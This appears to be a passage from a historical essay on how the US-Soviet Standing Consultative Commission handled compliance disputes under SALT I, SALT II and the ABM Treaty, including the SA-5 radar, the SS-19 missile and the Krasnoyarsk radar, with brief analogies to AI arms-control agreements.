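The SA-5 case supports him in part. Because Article VI had no numerical threshold, the Americans could object to what looked like a first step without waiting for a complete test programme. But the exception for instrumentation was also loosely worded, and it gave the Soviets their best defence. They could say that an air-defence radar was recording a missile test, and the 1972 texts did not specify how to tell whether this was true.

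The commission narrowed the exception after talks in 1977 and 1978. On 1 November 1978, Buchheim and Ustinov initialled an Agreed Statement on the ABM Treaty. Under the statement, an instrumentation radar did not count as "tested in an ABM mode" if it had been "constructed and used" only for instrumentation. The American exemption of 1972 had depended only on how a radar was used. An SA-5 radar built to guide anti-aircraft missiles would not qualify under the new wording, even if its operators used it only to record test flights.

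Buchheim and Ustinov also set out where instrumentation radars could stand:

| Type of instrumentation radar | Permitted location |
|---|---|
| Phased-array, potential above three million | ABM test ranges only |
| Phased-array, potential of three million or less, measuring strategic missiles in flight | ABM test ranges, or places to which test missiles fly |
| Phased-array, potential of three million or less, not measuring strategic missiles in flight | Anywhere |
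| Not phased-array | Anywhere |

These rules relied mostly on features that the other side could observe or estimate. Satellite photographs can show an antenna's area, but estimating its power requires other evidence. The Commissioners also agreed that a missile passing through a radar's field of view did not amount to tracking, so neither side could accuse the other on that basis alone. They left any remaining doubts about particular radars to the commission.

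The two Commissioners' statements have the same wording, and both describe it as part of a general understanding between the parties, so neither government could later dismiss it as the other's opinion, as the Soviets could with the American definition of April 1972. The agreement took effect on the day the Commissioners initialled it.

Graybeal had left the commission two years earlier, and his successor had already made this rule more specific when Graybeal praised general language to the senators. The administration of President George H. W. Bush later reported no known violations of the 1978 definition. That doesn't settle the argument over general and specific language, because a country can design around a rule without violating it. The agreement's strength was that it tightened an exception the Soviets had already used, while leaving the commission free to consider conduct that nobody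 had foreseen.

The Heritage Foundation judged the Soviet record much more harshly. It charged that since the Carter administration the Soviets had repeatedly tested anti-aircraft missiles in an ABM mode, at altitudes above 100,000 feet. Under the American statement of April 1972, one sign of ABM testing was a missile flying too high to intercept the targets of an air defence. The Soviets had never accepted that statement, so a high flight could justify a question in Geneva but did not by itself establish a breach.

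### The radar on Kamchatka

In October 1975 the Soviets installed a new radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula, in the area where their long-range test missiles came down. American analysts identified it as an ABM radar, so this time the dispute was over its location. The ABM Treaty allowed such radars outside permitted defence sites only at test ranges that were already in use or that both sides had agreed to add. If Kamchatka was not such a range, the Soviets had created a new one without American consent.

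On 26 April 1972, the American delegation had tried to prevent this kind of dispute by listing the existing ABM test ranges. It named White Sands in New Mexico and Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific for the United States, and an area near Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan for the Soviet Union. It added that any further range would need prior agreement. The Soviets neither confirmed nor corrected the list. They replied that the treaty's wording was clear enough and that each side could identify the other's ranges by national technical means.

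The American list was incomplete, or at least open to challenge. An older ABM radar was already on Kamchatka when the two governments signed the treaty, which arguably made the peninsula an existing test range. The Soviet delegation could have removed the doubt in 1972 by adding Kamchatka to the list.

Soviet crews could also put up the new radar in months rather than years. American officials watched this work because it could shorten the time needed to build a larger defence. Howard Stoertz of the CIA told the senators that the Soviets seemed to be preparing for one side possibly abandoning the treaty. The State Department nevertheless concluded that the new equipment did not count as "mobile" equipment, which the treaty banned. A single complete site would take about half a year to build, and a nationwide system would take years. Buchheim said that the United States had not raised the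 rapidly deployable radar in the commission.

The United States raised the radar's location to "set the record straight", although the State Department considered it strategically insignificant. The Soviets answered that a range with radar instrumentation had existed on Kamchatka when the treaty was signed, and offered to treat it as a current test range. The Americans continued the discussion because accepting that answer alone would have left the Soviets free to reveal other old ranges later.

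The United States obtained the complete list of Soviet ABM test ranges it had sought in 1972. The Soviets acknowledged that Sary Shagan and Kamchatka were their only ones, and the commission reached an agreement clarifying how a country could establish another. The Soviets kept the radar they had installed in October 1975 and gained recognition of a second range. Both sides could accept this without deciding whether the Soviets had been entitled to install the radar.

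### Shemya and PAVE PAWS

The Soviets also had questions about American radars. In 1973 the United States began building a large phased-array radar for verification, space tracking and early warning on Shemya, an island at the western end of Alaska's Aleutian chain. In 1975 the Soviet component suggested that it was an ABM radar, which the treaty would not have allowed there. The Americans discussed its purpose with the Soviets and believed they had resolved the concern. The radar began operating in early 1977.

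The Soviets had a diplomatic reason to ask about Shemya. Buchheim told the senators that the commission split its time on compliance almost equally between the two countries' conduct, because the Soviets insisted on a rough balance. If Soviet activities began to dominate, the Soviets would find something for the Americans to defend. But the question was also reasonable in its own right. The radar was powerful and had several declared uses, two of which fell under exceptions that depended on the owner's purpose.

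In October 1978 the Soviets made a broader complaint. The United States was building two phased-array radars called PAVE PAWS, at Otis Air Force Base in Massachusetts and Beale Air Force Base in California, to warn of missiles launched from submarines. The Soviets were concerned that these and other large American radars might provide the base for a nationwide defence, which Article I prohibited. Because the complaint covered the whole network, the United States could not fully answer it by showing that each radar stood in a permitted place. The complaint also suggests that the Soviets still had some doubts about the existing radars, even if the earlier talks had satisfied them about Shemya.

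The American component replied that PAVE PAWS was for early warning, would replace obsolete radars and would track objects in space as a secondary function. It then supplied technical information to show that the radars were not designed for missile defence, and explained that the other radars gave warning of attacks from other directions. According to the State Department's account, the Soviets "took note" of this, which means they received the explanation but did not necessarily accept it.

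Much of the technical information was already public, so the United States gave up little by sharing it. The Soviets could compare it with American publications and, once the radars were operating, with the signals they emitted. When the Americans asked about the SA-5, the Soviets gave them only a denial and a legal argument. The most reassuring evidence came from American sensors, which showed that the tracking had stopped.

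## The SS-19 missile and a term the treaty never defined

The two governments eventually agreed on clearer rules for radars. They had signed the Interim Agreement without being able to agree on what counted as a "heavy" missile, although one of its main limits depended on the term. Article II barred both sides from converting launchers for light intercontinental missiles, or for types deployed before 1964, into launchers for newer heavy ones. By early 1975 the Soviets were replacing the SS-11, a light missile, with the SS-19, which had about 50 percent more volume. The United States raised the issue in the commission, which could not settle it.

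Size mattered because a larger missile can carry more warheads or heavier ones, and American planners feared an attack on their Minuteman silos. The largest Soviet missile in 1972 was the SS-9. Kissinger told Ford that the agreement froze the number of launchers for heavy missiles at 308. Article II was meant to stop the Soviets from adding to that number by converting silos built for smaller missiles.

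### How the definition was lost

According to the Defense Department paper attached to Connor's memo, the American negotiators wanted a cap on heavy launchers, a limit on the growth of silos, and a definition of "heavy" that would stop light missiles from getting bigger. They got the cap and the silo limit, but not the definition.

The Americans proposed defining a heavy missile as any missile larger than about 70 cubic metres, roughly the volume of the SS-11. The Soviets refused. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979) reports that Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told senators in 1972 that the Soviets saw no need for a definition because both sides "knew what was meant". According to Graybeal, the Soviets knew how big the SS-19 would be and would not accept a rule against it.

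The Americans had some warning of this. Senator Charles Percy recalled in 1979 that the Soviets had spoken of building a missile halfway in size between the SS-11 and the SS-9. Graybeal replied that this came from a conversation between two advisers and was not an official statement, but he agreed that the Americans had expected new and probably larger missiles.

The delegation was also short of time. On 19 May 1972, Kissinger (1972), then Nixon's national security adviser, wrote to Smith that the president wanted a final agreement by 24 May. Moscow had complained that the Americans were moving too slowly, and had listed the definition of heavy missiles among the points still open. By 23 May the delegation had drafted a unilateral statement in case the Soviets held out, according to a telegram in the State Department's records.

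The US delegation made the statement on 26 May, the day the two governments signed. It said it regretted that the Soviets would not accept a common definition of a heavy missile. The United States would therefore treat a missile as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile either side then had in service. The delegation expected the Soviets to take this into account, but the Soviet delegation made clear that it disagreed. Kissinger later admitted to Ford that the United States had never explained what it meant by "significantly".

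### A limit on the silo

The two sides did agree, in a statement reprinted in *SALT I Interim Agreement*, not to significantly increase silo dimensions when modernising their missiles. Smith then said that this meant an increase of no more than 10 to 15 percent, and Semenov confirmed that the Soviets understood it the same way.

Leaders had haggled over this at the Moscow summit. In one exchange, the Soviet side called the word "insignificant" very vague and suggested a percentage, so that legislators in either country would have no doubts (State Department, *Memorandum of Conversation*). When Gromyko said in another meeting that he could "in general" accept 10 to 15 percent, Kissinger complained that they had wasted three hours with Brezhnev and two with Gromyko (State Department, *Memorandum of Conversations*).

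Even the percentage was ambiguous, because it did not specify whether a silo could grow in depth, diameter or both. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume rises in proportion to its depth and to the square of its diameter. Making it 15 percent deeper adds 15 percent to the volume, making it 15 percent wider adds about 32 percent, and doing both adds about 52 percent. Paul Nitze, a member of the American delegation, told Congress in 1972 that the limit allowed a 15 percent increase in one dimension, or possibly some combination of the two, but not the full amount in both. Kissinger told Ford three years later that the two sides had never fully settled this.

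According to Graybeal, the limit was mainly meant to keep the SS-9 out of SS-11 silos, and it did, because the missile was too big for them even after the permitted enlargement. But the SS-19 was smaller than the SS-9, and its designers made better use of the space in the silo. Carl Duckett of the CIA told Ford that the Soviets had deepened some silos by 15 percent but that these had a smaller diameter. As far as American intelligence could tell, the Soviets had kept within the limit. Graybeal told the senators that "no one should have dreamed" that the limit would solve the SS-19 problem.

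The silo limit, like the limits on launchers, covered something satellites could see. But the Americans were worried about how much a missile could carry, which the silo limit controlled only loosely.

### From the first test to April 1975

The Soviets first tested the SS-19 in April 1973. Percy asked why the United States had taken almost two years to raise it. Raymond McCrory of the CIA answered that analysts could not estimate the missile's volume with any precision until some time after the first test. Graybeal added that officials in Washington had disagreed about how to approach the problem. The delay probably made little difference, since the Soviets had already rejected the American definition when the missile existed only as a plan or a prototype.

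By early 1975 the Soviets had begun deploying the SS-19. The Defense Department paper acknowledged that they had broken neither Article II nor the silo limit, but Ford decided to raise the matter anyway to prevent "further erosion" of the distinction between light and heavy missiles.

At the special session that began in January, the American component argued that the SS-19 was "significantly greater" in volume than the SS-11, in the sense of the 1972 unilateral statement. It also said that both sides must treat any missile with more volume or throw-weight than the SS-19 as heavy. Throw-weight is, roughly, the weight of the warheads and the equipment that releases them. The second point mattered more because it drew a new line just above the missile the Americans were complaining about, which looked more like an opening bid in a negotiation than a compliance question.

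The Soviets replied that the negotiators had considered the subject at length and resolved it in 1972. The Interim Agreement limited launchers, not missiles, so the commission had no basis for taking it up. In April the two components agreed to defer the discussion because the SALT II delegations were already working on a definition.

Graybeal favoured this. If two groups negotiated the same issue, he told the senators, "you are likely to buy the same horse twice". The United States might make a concession in the commission to get a definition, and then have to make another in SALT II to keep it.

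The president's advisers had already accepted most of the Soviet argument in private. At the National Security Council meeting on 5 March 1975, Kissinger said he thought the Soviets were acting legally. Schlesinger said that they had violated the unilateral American statement but not the treaty, and concluded that such statements "make you feel good, but not much else". He also found it ironic that only the United States could be accused of breaking its word by building a similar missile, since it had accepted its own statement and the Soviets had not.

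The United States was planning a new missile of its own, the MX. Kissinger said that it would be in the same class as the SS-19 even without larger silos, and that American silos had more unused space than Soviet ones. A strict reading of "heavy" would therefore have counted against the MX too.

### The SALT II definition

Officials at the March meeting also briefly discussed how to write a better rule. William Clements, the deputy defence secretary, pointed out that volume was a poor measure of what a missile could do, because designers were fitting more and more into small spaces. Fred Iklé said this was why the United States was trying to get a definition based on throw-weight. Kissinger replied that the Soviets would "never accept" one.

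The Soviets eventually accepted the definition. American papers attached to the *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) still listed it as unresolved that November, but by the following January the Soviets seemed to have agreed in principle that the new treaty should contain one.

Under the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), the formal name of SALT II, a missile was heavy if it exceeded the heaviest light missile already deployed in either of two respects:

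- launch-weight, the weight of the fully loaded missile at launch;
- throw-weight, the combined weight of its re-entry vehicles, the devices for releasing and aiming them, and any decoys or other aids for getting past defences.

The SS-19 was the heaviest light missile, so the Soviets kept it as a light missile and the Americans got a ceiling on anything bigger. Kissinger had told Ford in 1975 that this was one of his aims. SALT II also replaced the 10 to 15 percent rule with a 32 percent limit on the growth of a silo's volume, which each side could use for depth, diameter or both. A 15 percent increase in diameter alone would have produced almost exactly the same growth.

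But the treaty gave no weights in kilograms. The United States announced that it would use 90,000 kilograms for launch-weight and 3,600 for throw-weight, and the Soviets said nothing. Senator Glenn thought the United States was repeating its mistake of 1972. McCrory answered that the figures applied only to a new American missile and were not meant to describe the SS-19. Glenn had reason to worry, but the position had improved because the two sides now agreed on what made a missile heavy. Any dispute would be over a question of fact, how much the SS-19 weighed.

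### The agreement as presented to Congress

Graybeal recalled that when he went to Congress about the SS-19, someone told him that even if the missile was not a technical violation, it certainly violated the agreement "as presented to Congress". The critics had good evidence for this. In a briefing on 15 June 1972, Kissinger had said that the agreement prohibited converting light missiles into heavy ones and that the limit on silos reinforced that ban. Melvin Laird, then the defense secretary, had told Senator Jackson in writing that the Soviets could increase the volume of their light missiles by only about 30 percent, and the SS-19 went well beyond that.

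*SALT I Revisited* goes further and contends that the American negotiators believed both sides had accepted their general definition. This is hard to reconcile with the unilateral statement, which opened with regret that the Soviets had not done so. The Heritage Foundation's more careful study of the year before concluded that missiles like the SS-19 violated the spirit of SALT I, as Americans defined it, but not its letter. It also attributed the gaps in the text to Moscow's refusal to define terms that would restrict weapons it was developing. Graybeal's account of the negotiations supports this.

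The critics could have made a stronger argument from the Soviets' own position. If both sides knew what "heavy" meant in 1972, Moscow should have respected that shared meaning. But the SS-19 was bigger than the SS-11 and smaller than the SS-9, so the word's ordinary meaning did not settle whether the missile was heavy.

Graybeal answered that only the text and the interpretations both sides had accepted were binding. Officials could explain an agreement to Congress but could not change its meaning by doing so. For the same reason, he dismissed appeals to the spirit of an agreement, which he called an "American invention".

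A Soviet unilateral statement shows why the United States also needed this rule. On 17 May 1972, Semenov said that if America's NATO allies added missile submarines, the Soviet Union could add a corresponding number. Smith rejected this on 24 May, and both men repeated their positions on the day of the signing. If one side's declaration could bind the other, Moscow could have used Semenov's statement to claim extra submarines.

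Graybeal was right about the law, but the agreement did less than Congress had been led to expect, as the critics said. Washington was mostly responsible for that gap. In June 1972 Kissinger had warned that the new relationship with Moscow would be in danger if anyone challenged numbers that the agreement omitted but on which the American interpretation was beyond doubt. Laird's 30 percent hardly fit that description. He had given the figure to a senator, but it had no standing with the Soviets, as Kissinger himself told Ford. The SS-19 is better evidence of hard bargaining than of the wider pattern of Soviet cheating that some critics saw.

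### What unilateral statements could do

Buchheim thought unilateral statements were still useful for telling the other side what the United States wanted, provided nobody in Washington mistook them for obligations. On 20 May 1972, the US delegation had said that deploying mobile land-based missiles would be inconsistent with the Interim Agreement's objectives. Graybeal said the Soviets had tested such a missile, the SS-16, and could have deployed it, but he did not know whether the statement had influenced them.

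A statement about one's own plans was more dependable. Senator Jacob Javits's example was a declaration that the United States would keep sharing nuclear information with its European allies under SALT II. Graybeal agreed that this could help, because if the Soviets later complained in the commission, the Americans could reply that they had given notice. But he warned against reading silence as consent, because the other side could still object later.

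Muskie thought these statements were politically tempting at home because they could reassure doubtful senators and win a few votes. Glenn wanted the Senate to insist either that the Soviets accept the American interpretations in SALT II or that any breach of them would be grounds for ending the treaty. His proposal would have made it harder to cover up a disagreement with a statement, but the United States might also have lost the treaty as a result.

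### Where the commission's work stopped

The commission's charter did not prevent it from negotiating a definition of "heavy". Article XIII allowed it to consider amendments and further limits, and Graybeal thought it could be used to amend existing agreements if later talks stalled. But he wanted the commission and the SALT negotiations to remain separate. He thought the Commissioner should follow the negotiations closely, learn why each provision was there, and warn the negotiators about wording likely to cause trouble. The negotiators, in his view, should not leave a problem to the commission merely because they could not solve it.

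The commission had done well when the two governments had already agreed on the main point. For example, the Interim Agreement required the Soviets to dismantle old launchers, and the commission wrote the procedures. But the governments had not agreed on missile size before the SS-19 dispute. Any definition would have decided whether the missile, which the Soviets were already deploying, was legal, and they had no reason to concede the point in the commission without getting something in return. The SALT II delegations could trade a definition against other limits. An AI agreement that restricted "superintelligence" without defining it would leave a US–China commission in a similar position.

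SALT II followed Graybeal's advice only in part. It named the existing heavy bombers but left the commission to agree on criteria for which future aircraft would count. Graybeal was generally satisfied with how the treaty used the commission, but he told the senators that officials in Washington were having difficulty with these criteria and had not yet tried to negotiate them with the Soviets.

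## The Krasnoyarsk radar and the commission in the 1980s

In spring 1980 the commission stopped working on procedures for SALT II, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the Senate's failure to approve the treaty. Ronald Reagan, an opponent of SALT II, became president the following January. According to Everard's *Arms Control Discourse*, the session due in March 1981 slipped to 27 May while the new administration argued over whether to keep observing the SALT agreements and using the commission. The administration decided to do both for the time being. The commission kept meeting through the decade but could not resolve the clearest Soviet breach of the ABM Treaty, a radar in the middle of Siberia.

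### A radar in the wrong place

American intelligence discovered the large phased-array radar in July 1983, while the Soviets were still building it near Krasnoyarsk. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, which contains Reagan's instructions for a 1988 review of the ABM Treaty, places it more than 700 kilometres from the nearest Soviet border. The radar faced northeast, across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the border and facing outward, so an early-warning radar at this site broke both parts of the rule.

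The Soviets said the radar was for tracking objects in space. The 1972 agreed statements let either side build a large radar for that purpose anywhere, so the dispute came down to what this one was for. The Americans had several reasons to doubt the Soviet answer:

- It resembled other radars that the Soviets had themselves described as early-warning radars.
- Its antenna pointed towards the horizon, where attacking missiles would first appear, and not higher up, where a space-tracking radar would do most of its work.
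- It filled a major gap in the Soviet network for detecting missile attacks.
- It would only occasionally be able to track satellites in medium and high orbits, and other Soviet radars were better suited to the job.
- It could not follow spacecraft from the existing Soviet ranges as they entered orbit or landed.

The Soviets replied that the radar's "electrical axis" would have a different elevation from the antenna. This was possible with a phased-array radar, but it did not explain why the builders had pointed the antenna at the horizon.

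An internal Soviet document nearly settles whether the radar violated the treaty. On 24 December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, a Soviet official who worked on arms control, wrote in a note posted by George Washington University that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI. He explained that the antenna faced inwards to cover a missile threat from the northeast. He also wrote that the Americans had received many explanations about space tracking and disputed them.

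The Soviets probably chose the site to save money. Closing the same gap legally would have taken one or two radars in the far northeast of Siberia, a long way from the main transport routes.

### The exchanges in Geneva

The American Commissioner was now Richard Ellis, a general who had commanded the Strategic Air Command. At the autumn session of 1983, he told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar violated the treaty and asked that construction stop until the two sides resolved the dispute. Starodubov refused and called the charge "groundless". The Washington Times made the exchange public in *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, which drew on a secret report that administration sources had given it.

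The press had reported on the radar before Ellis raised it. The Heritage Foundation cited a newspaper column about the radar, dated 27 July 1983, when it urged the United States to abandon the treaty unless Moscow could refute the evidence against it. In 1975 the Soviets had stopped using the SA-5 radar to track missiles without anyone outside the two governments knowing that they had been challenged, but they could not stop work at Krasnoyarsk so discreetly.

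By the spring of 1985 the US and Soviet components were mostly repeating themselves. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985), a set of papers prepared for that October's session, summarises their arguments. The Americans called the space-tracking explanation implausible and demanded that the Soviets dismantle the radar. The Soviets gave more details of its supposed space-tracking role, argued that nobody could establish a violation before it began to operate, and said that stopping or dismantling it was "out of the question".

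The Soviet argument about timing had some logic, since the exception for space tracking depended on a radar's purpose. But if the United States had waited for the Krasnoyarsk radar to start operating, it would have lost most of the warning time that the treaty's radar rules were meant to provide.

For the October session, all the American agencies recommended that Ellis repeat the president's finding that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation, demand its dismantlement "in the strongest terms" and avoid detailed technical discussion of the space-tracking claim. Washington had earlier offered to let experts discuss whether the radar could serve manned space flights, and the agencies did not want Ellis to renew the offer. If the Soviets had nothing significant to add, he could drop the subject for the session after telling them that their contribution had been "highly negative".

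The Americans were right to disbelieve the explanation, and further talks about satellites might only have given the builders more time. But these instructions left the Commissioners little to do except read out their governments' positions.

### Findings in public

In the 1970s the United States had usually waited for the Soviets to explain themselves in Geneva before reaching a conclusion. Under Reagan it announced formal findings, partly because Congress had asked for them. The first report went to Congress in January 1984, after a single commission session on Krasnoyarsk. The Congressional Record's *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements* (1984) reprints a summary that covers seven subjects and concludes that the radar "almost certainly" violated the ABM Treaty. A second report, in February 1985, dropped the qualification.

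The United States had taken about four years, from 1973 to 1977, to reach a conclusion on the III-X silos, because their purpose became clear only gradually during construction. It needed less time for the Krasnoyarsk radar, because satellite images showed the radar's location and the direction it faced from the start.

Other findings were more tentative. By early 1987, according to the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, the administration considered the evidence on upgraded anti-aircraft missiles "insufficient" to assess compliance and the evidence on reloading ABM launchers ambiguous. It nevertheless added to each finding that Soviet activities suggested possible preparations for a nationwide missile defence. The commission could discuss such ambiguous cases without either side alleging a violation. Once the administration had published them in a report on "noncompliance",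 the Soviets could expect even an honest explanation to be treated as an answer to an accusation.

The publicity also revived old disputes. James McClure, a Republican senator from Idaho, put his own list of violations in the Congressional Record beside the president's report. His list included the III-X silos, an issue the United States had closed in 1977, and the SS-19, which Ford's advisers had privately considered legal. Everard notes that a presidential advisory committee also accused the Soviets over the SS-19, although the president's 1985 report did not.

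US allies heard the American charges but not the Soviet replies. In December 1986 Lord Kennet asked the British government what Moscow had said in the commission about Krasnoyarsk. Baroness Young answered that the proceedings were confidential and that the Americans had not received a satisfactory reply (Hansard (1986)). Six days later, Katayev wrote his note admitting the contradiction.

### What Washington wanted to raise

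The commission also had opponents in Washington. In March 1985 the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported "considerable sentiment" in the administration for scrapping the commission. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, complained that year that it had not resolved any significant compliance issue.

The October 1985 papers show how hard it had become to agree on an agenda. They list sixteen American subjects, six Soviet complaints and a Soviet proposal on dismantling submarines, all for a session that Washington had decided to shorten. By 1979, the United States had raised only eight compliance questions. In a covering memo, the head of the CIA's arms control staff called the executive branch "once again highly fractured" over its plans for the commission, as it had been for several years.

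The agencies disagreed over whether to raise seven of the subjects at all:

| Subject | In favour of raising it | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Throw-weight of a submarine missile | Defense Secretary's office | State, Joint Chiefs, arms control agency, director of central intelligence, Ellis |
| Suspected deployment of the SS-16 mobile missile | Defense Secretary's office | State, Joint Chiefs, arms control agency, Ellis |
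| Biological weapons | Defense Secretary's office, Joint Chiefs | State, arms control agency, Ellis |
| How to count mobile missiles | State, Ellis | Defense Secretary's office, Joint Chiefs, arms control agency |
| Production and range of the Backfire bomber | Defense Secretary's office | State, Joint Chiefs, arms control agency, Ellis |
| Rapid reloading of ABM launchers | Defense Secretary's office, Joint Chiefs | State, arms control agency, Ellis |
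| Mobile missiles at old SS-7 missile sites | State, Defense Secretary's office, Joint Chiefs, arms control agency | Ellis |

Ellis and Defense Secretary Weinberger's office disagreed on all seven subjects. Ellis wanted to raise only one, and Weinberger's office wanted to raise only the other six. Ellis was no dove, so his reluctance probably reflected what he thought the commission could usefully do. He argued, for example, that the Soviets already knew of the American concern about the old SS-7 sites, and that repeating it might reveal how uncertain the Americans were. Weinberger's office feared that silence would look like acceptance. It argued that dropping the question of reloading would signal that Soviet denials were good enough.

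Some of the items were a poor use of the commission. The Americans had brought up biological weapons at nine sessions since 1981, although the commission had no authority over the treaty that banned them. The Defense Secretary's office also wanted to keep pressing the Soviets about building more than 30 Backfire bombers a year, even though the latest American estimate was about 28.

In 1979 Graybeal knew of no case in which the United States had failed to raise an issue because it needed to protect intelligence sources. By 1985 the submarine missile had become such a case. Reagan had judged it a technical violation, but the government did not raise it at two successive sessions, and most agencies still wanted to keep quiet because of how the United States had learned of it.

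The dispute over reloading shows how instructions from Washington could prevent the commission from doing its ordinary work. The ABM Treaty banned systems for "rapid reload" without defining the term. In 1983 the Americans saw the Soviets reload ABM launchers in what they called a relatively short time. When they raised this in spring 1985, Starodubov asked whether they meant an hour, a day or a year. He recalled an American negotiator saying in 1975, about a different type of missile, that rapid meant minutes or perhaps an hour or two. His question was fair, and the commission could have worked out a definition, as it had for testing "in an ABM mode". The State Department and the arms control agency advised against discussing the term until Washington had agreed on its meaning. Three years later the State Department's instructions still told the American delegation not to discuss any definition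 of rapid reload, Soviet or American.

Washington was also divided over a Soviet offer. In April 1985 the Soviets proposed a procedure, first negotiated in 1979, for removing missile tubes from old submarines. State wanted to accept it in exchange for rules on dismantling heavy bombers, which no agreed procedure covered. The United States believed that the Soviets had exceeded SALT II's limit on launchers and bombers, partly because they had counted some Bison bombers as tankers. Under State's plan, the Soviets might have had to destroy up to 30 Bisons or an equal number of other weapons. Ellis favoured a wider set of temporary procedures, with agreed figures on both sides' forces. The Defense Secretary's office and the Joint Chiefs objected that the Soviets would use the submarine procedure to turn old missile submarines into cruise-missile carriers, and that they should not be rewarded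 for reductions they were already obliged to make.

The military objection was serious because the Soviets had already converted one submarine this way. But State and Ellis were proposing the kind of work the commission had done best, which was writing rules about physical features that both sides could check.

### Coded test data and the SS-25

Two disputes over SALT II were harder to resolve. One was about telemetry, the measurements a missile radios back to its builders during a test flight. SALT II allowed each side to encrypt this data except when doing so impeded verification. The Americans said that the Soviets were now encrypting nearly all of it on new missiles.

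In the commission, the Soviets asked which channels the United States needed. The treaty made this a reasonable question, but Everard points out that an honest answer would have told the Soviets how the Americans checked compliance and what to hide. The Americans instead asked the Soviets to return to their practices of June 1979, when the two governments signed SALT II. The proposal was sensible because it set a standard without listing the channels, but the Soviets did not accept it.

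The general wording on concealment that Graybeal had praised in 1979 let the Americans object to coded data, but they could not safely say what would satisfy them.

Encryption also complicated the dispute over the SS-25, a mobile missile that the Soviets first tested in February 1983. SALT II allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile, and the Soviets had already used theirs on the SS-24. They said the SS-25 was a modernised version of the older SS-13. To count as one, it had to stay within 5 percent of the SS-13's length, diameter, launch-weight and throw-weight, with the same number of stages and type of fuel. American analysts estimated that the SS-25's throw-weight was about 90 percent greater than the SS-13's.

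In June 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, replied that the Americans had miscounted. He said they had left the guidance device and equipment for getting past missile defences out of the SS-13's throw-weight, and had included test instruments in the SS-25's. Everard cites two outside reviews of this argument. The Arms Control Association, an American group that supported the SALT agreements, thought the charge would remain weak until the administration explained its method. A group at Stanford saw a reasonable, if legalistic, case for the Soviet position.

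The commission could have examined how to calculate throw-weight. But the agencies recommended that Ellis tell the Soviets in October 1985 that the violation was irreversible, because they could not unlearn what they had learned from the tests. He was then to "not pursue the matter further". The Soviets had been slightly more forthcoming that spring, when they volunteered that they had deployed 18 SS-25 launchers, but they were still encrypting the data that might have supported their case.

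In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer observe the Interim Agreement or SALT II, mainly because of Soviet violations. At Moscow's request, the commission held a special session in July. The Americans promised not to deploy more strategic missiles and bombers, or more missile warheads, than the Soviet Union, provided the threat did not change significantly. They asked the Soviets to show similar restraint. According to the State Department's record, the Soviet response was negative. In November the United States exceeded a SALT II limit by deploying its 131st bomber equipped for cruise missiles. The commission now dealt mostly with the ABM Treaty.

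### Thule and Fylingdales

The Soviets had complaints too, and the strongest was about American early-warning stations at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales Moor in England. Both stations dated from before the ABM Treaty, and the United States was replacing their radars with large phased-array ones. The treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the owner's "national territory", and neither site was in the United States. The Soviets raised the matter in the commission soon after the Americans raised Krasnoyarsk.

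The Americans argued that the treaty restricted only radars deployed "in the future". In their view, it exempted the two existing sites, not just the equipment there in 1972, so they could modernise them. They added that the Soviets had claimed the same right for their own early-warning network.

The argument had some merit. Good warning of an attack makes both sides safer, and radars in Greenland and England would have done little to defend American cities. But the treaty did not explicitly exempt sites, and the agreed statements specifically restricted large phased-array radars. Before Reagan took office, the US Air Force had told Congress that it would not build such radars at the two stations, partly because of possible conflicts with the treaty. The American negotiators of 1972 later disagreed about the new radars. Gerard Smith thought they probably violated the treaty, while Graybeal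 defended them.

In October 1985 the Soviets offered to stop building at Krasnoyarsk if the United States gave up both new radars. The Americans refused. The offer would have rewarded the Soviets for halting a violation without requiring them to dismantle what they had built. A ruling on the two Western radars might still have been useful in itself, but the commission had no judge who could give one.

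The Soviets also complained in the commission about the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's research programme on a nationwide missile defence. In October 1985 the administration announced a new reading of the ABM Treaty, under which the United States could develop and test mobile or space-based defences if they used new technologies. In an agreed statement of 1972, the two sides had left future limits on such technologies to be discussed under Article XIII, which established the commission. By 1988 the American delegation had instructions to refer questions about future plans to a different negotiation, the Defense and Space Talks.

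### What the commission still settled

Despite all this, the commission reached an agreement in June 1985. The United States was still worried about Soviet air-defence radars operating at the Sary Shagan test range during missile-defence tests, the problem behind the SA-5 dispute. The new common understanding restricted the use of air-defence equipment there while strategic missiles or ABM interceptors were in flight. It reportedly made exceptions for air safety and for defending the range against hostile aircraft, provided the side that used an exception explained what it had done.

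That October the CIA's papers recorded no further instances of the activity the agreement covered. The agreement did not cover the use of ABM radars during launches of anti-aircraft missiles, or their use alongside air-defence radars when no missile was flying. The Americans continued to object to both kinds of simultaneous operation. As in 1978, the two sides had resolved part of a problem by writing a narrower rule.

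The two sides also had a common understanding on unexplained nuclear incidents. At the end of the spring 1985 session, the Americans suggested drafting special messages for such emergencies. The Soviet Commissioner answered that they could return to the idea if necessary, and the Americans confirmed that both sides would use the messages agreed in 1976 if needed. The American agencies then recommended not raising the matter in October. This part of the commission's work is the closest to the AI incident channel, and it continued while the two sides were accusing each other of violations.

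A later dispute began in 1987, when the Soviets dismantled two ABM radars at Sary Shagan and moved parts of them to Gomel, where the treaty allowed no such radars. The Soviets said the parts were for civilian use. The Americans considered the move an illegal deployment, citing a support base that the Soviets had built there for one of the radars. The Soviets let American officials inspect the parts that December, although the treaty did not require it, and later offered to destroy them. The two governments agreed on procedures in December 1988, and the Soviets destroyed the parts that winter.

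American and Soviet officials also discussed Gomel outside the commission, going over it at length during a meeting of foreign ministers in September 1988, according to a State Department record. But the case shows that Moscow would give up equipment it valued little, even when Washington had publicly called it a violation.

### How the Krasnoyarsk dispute ended

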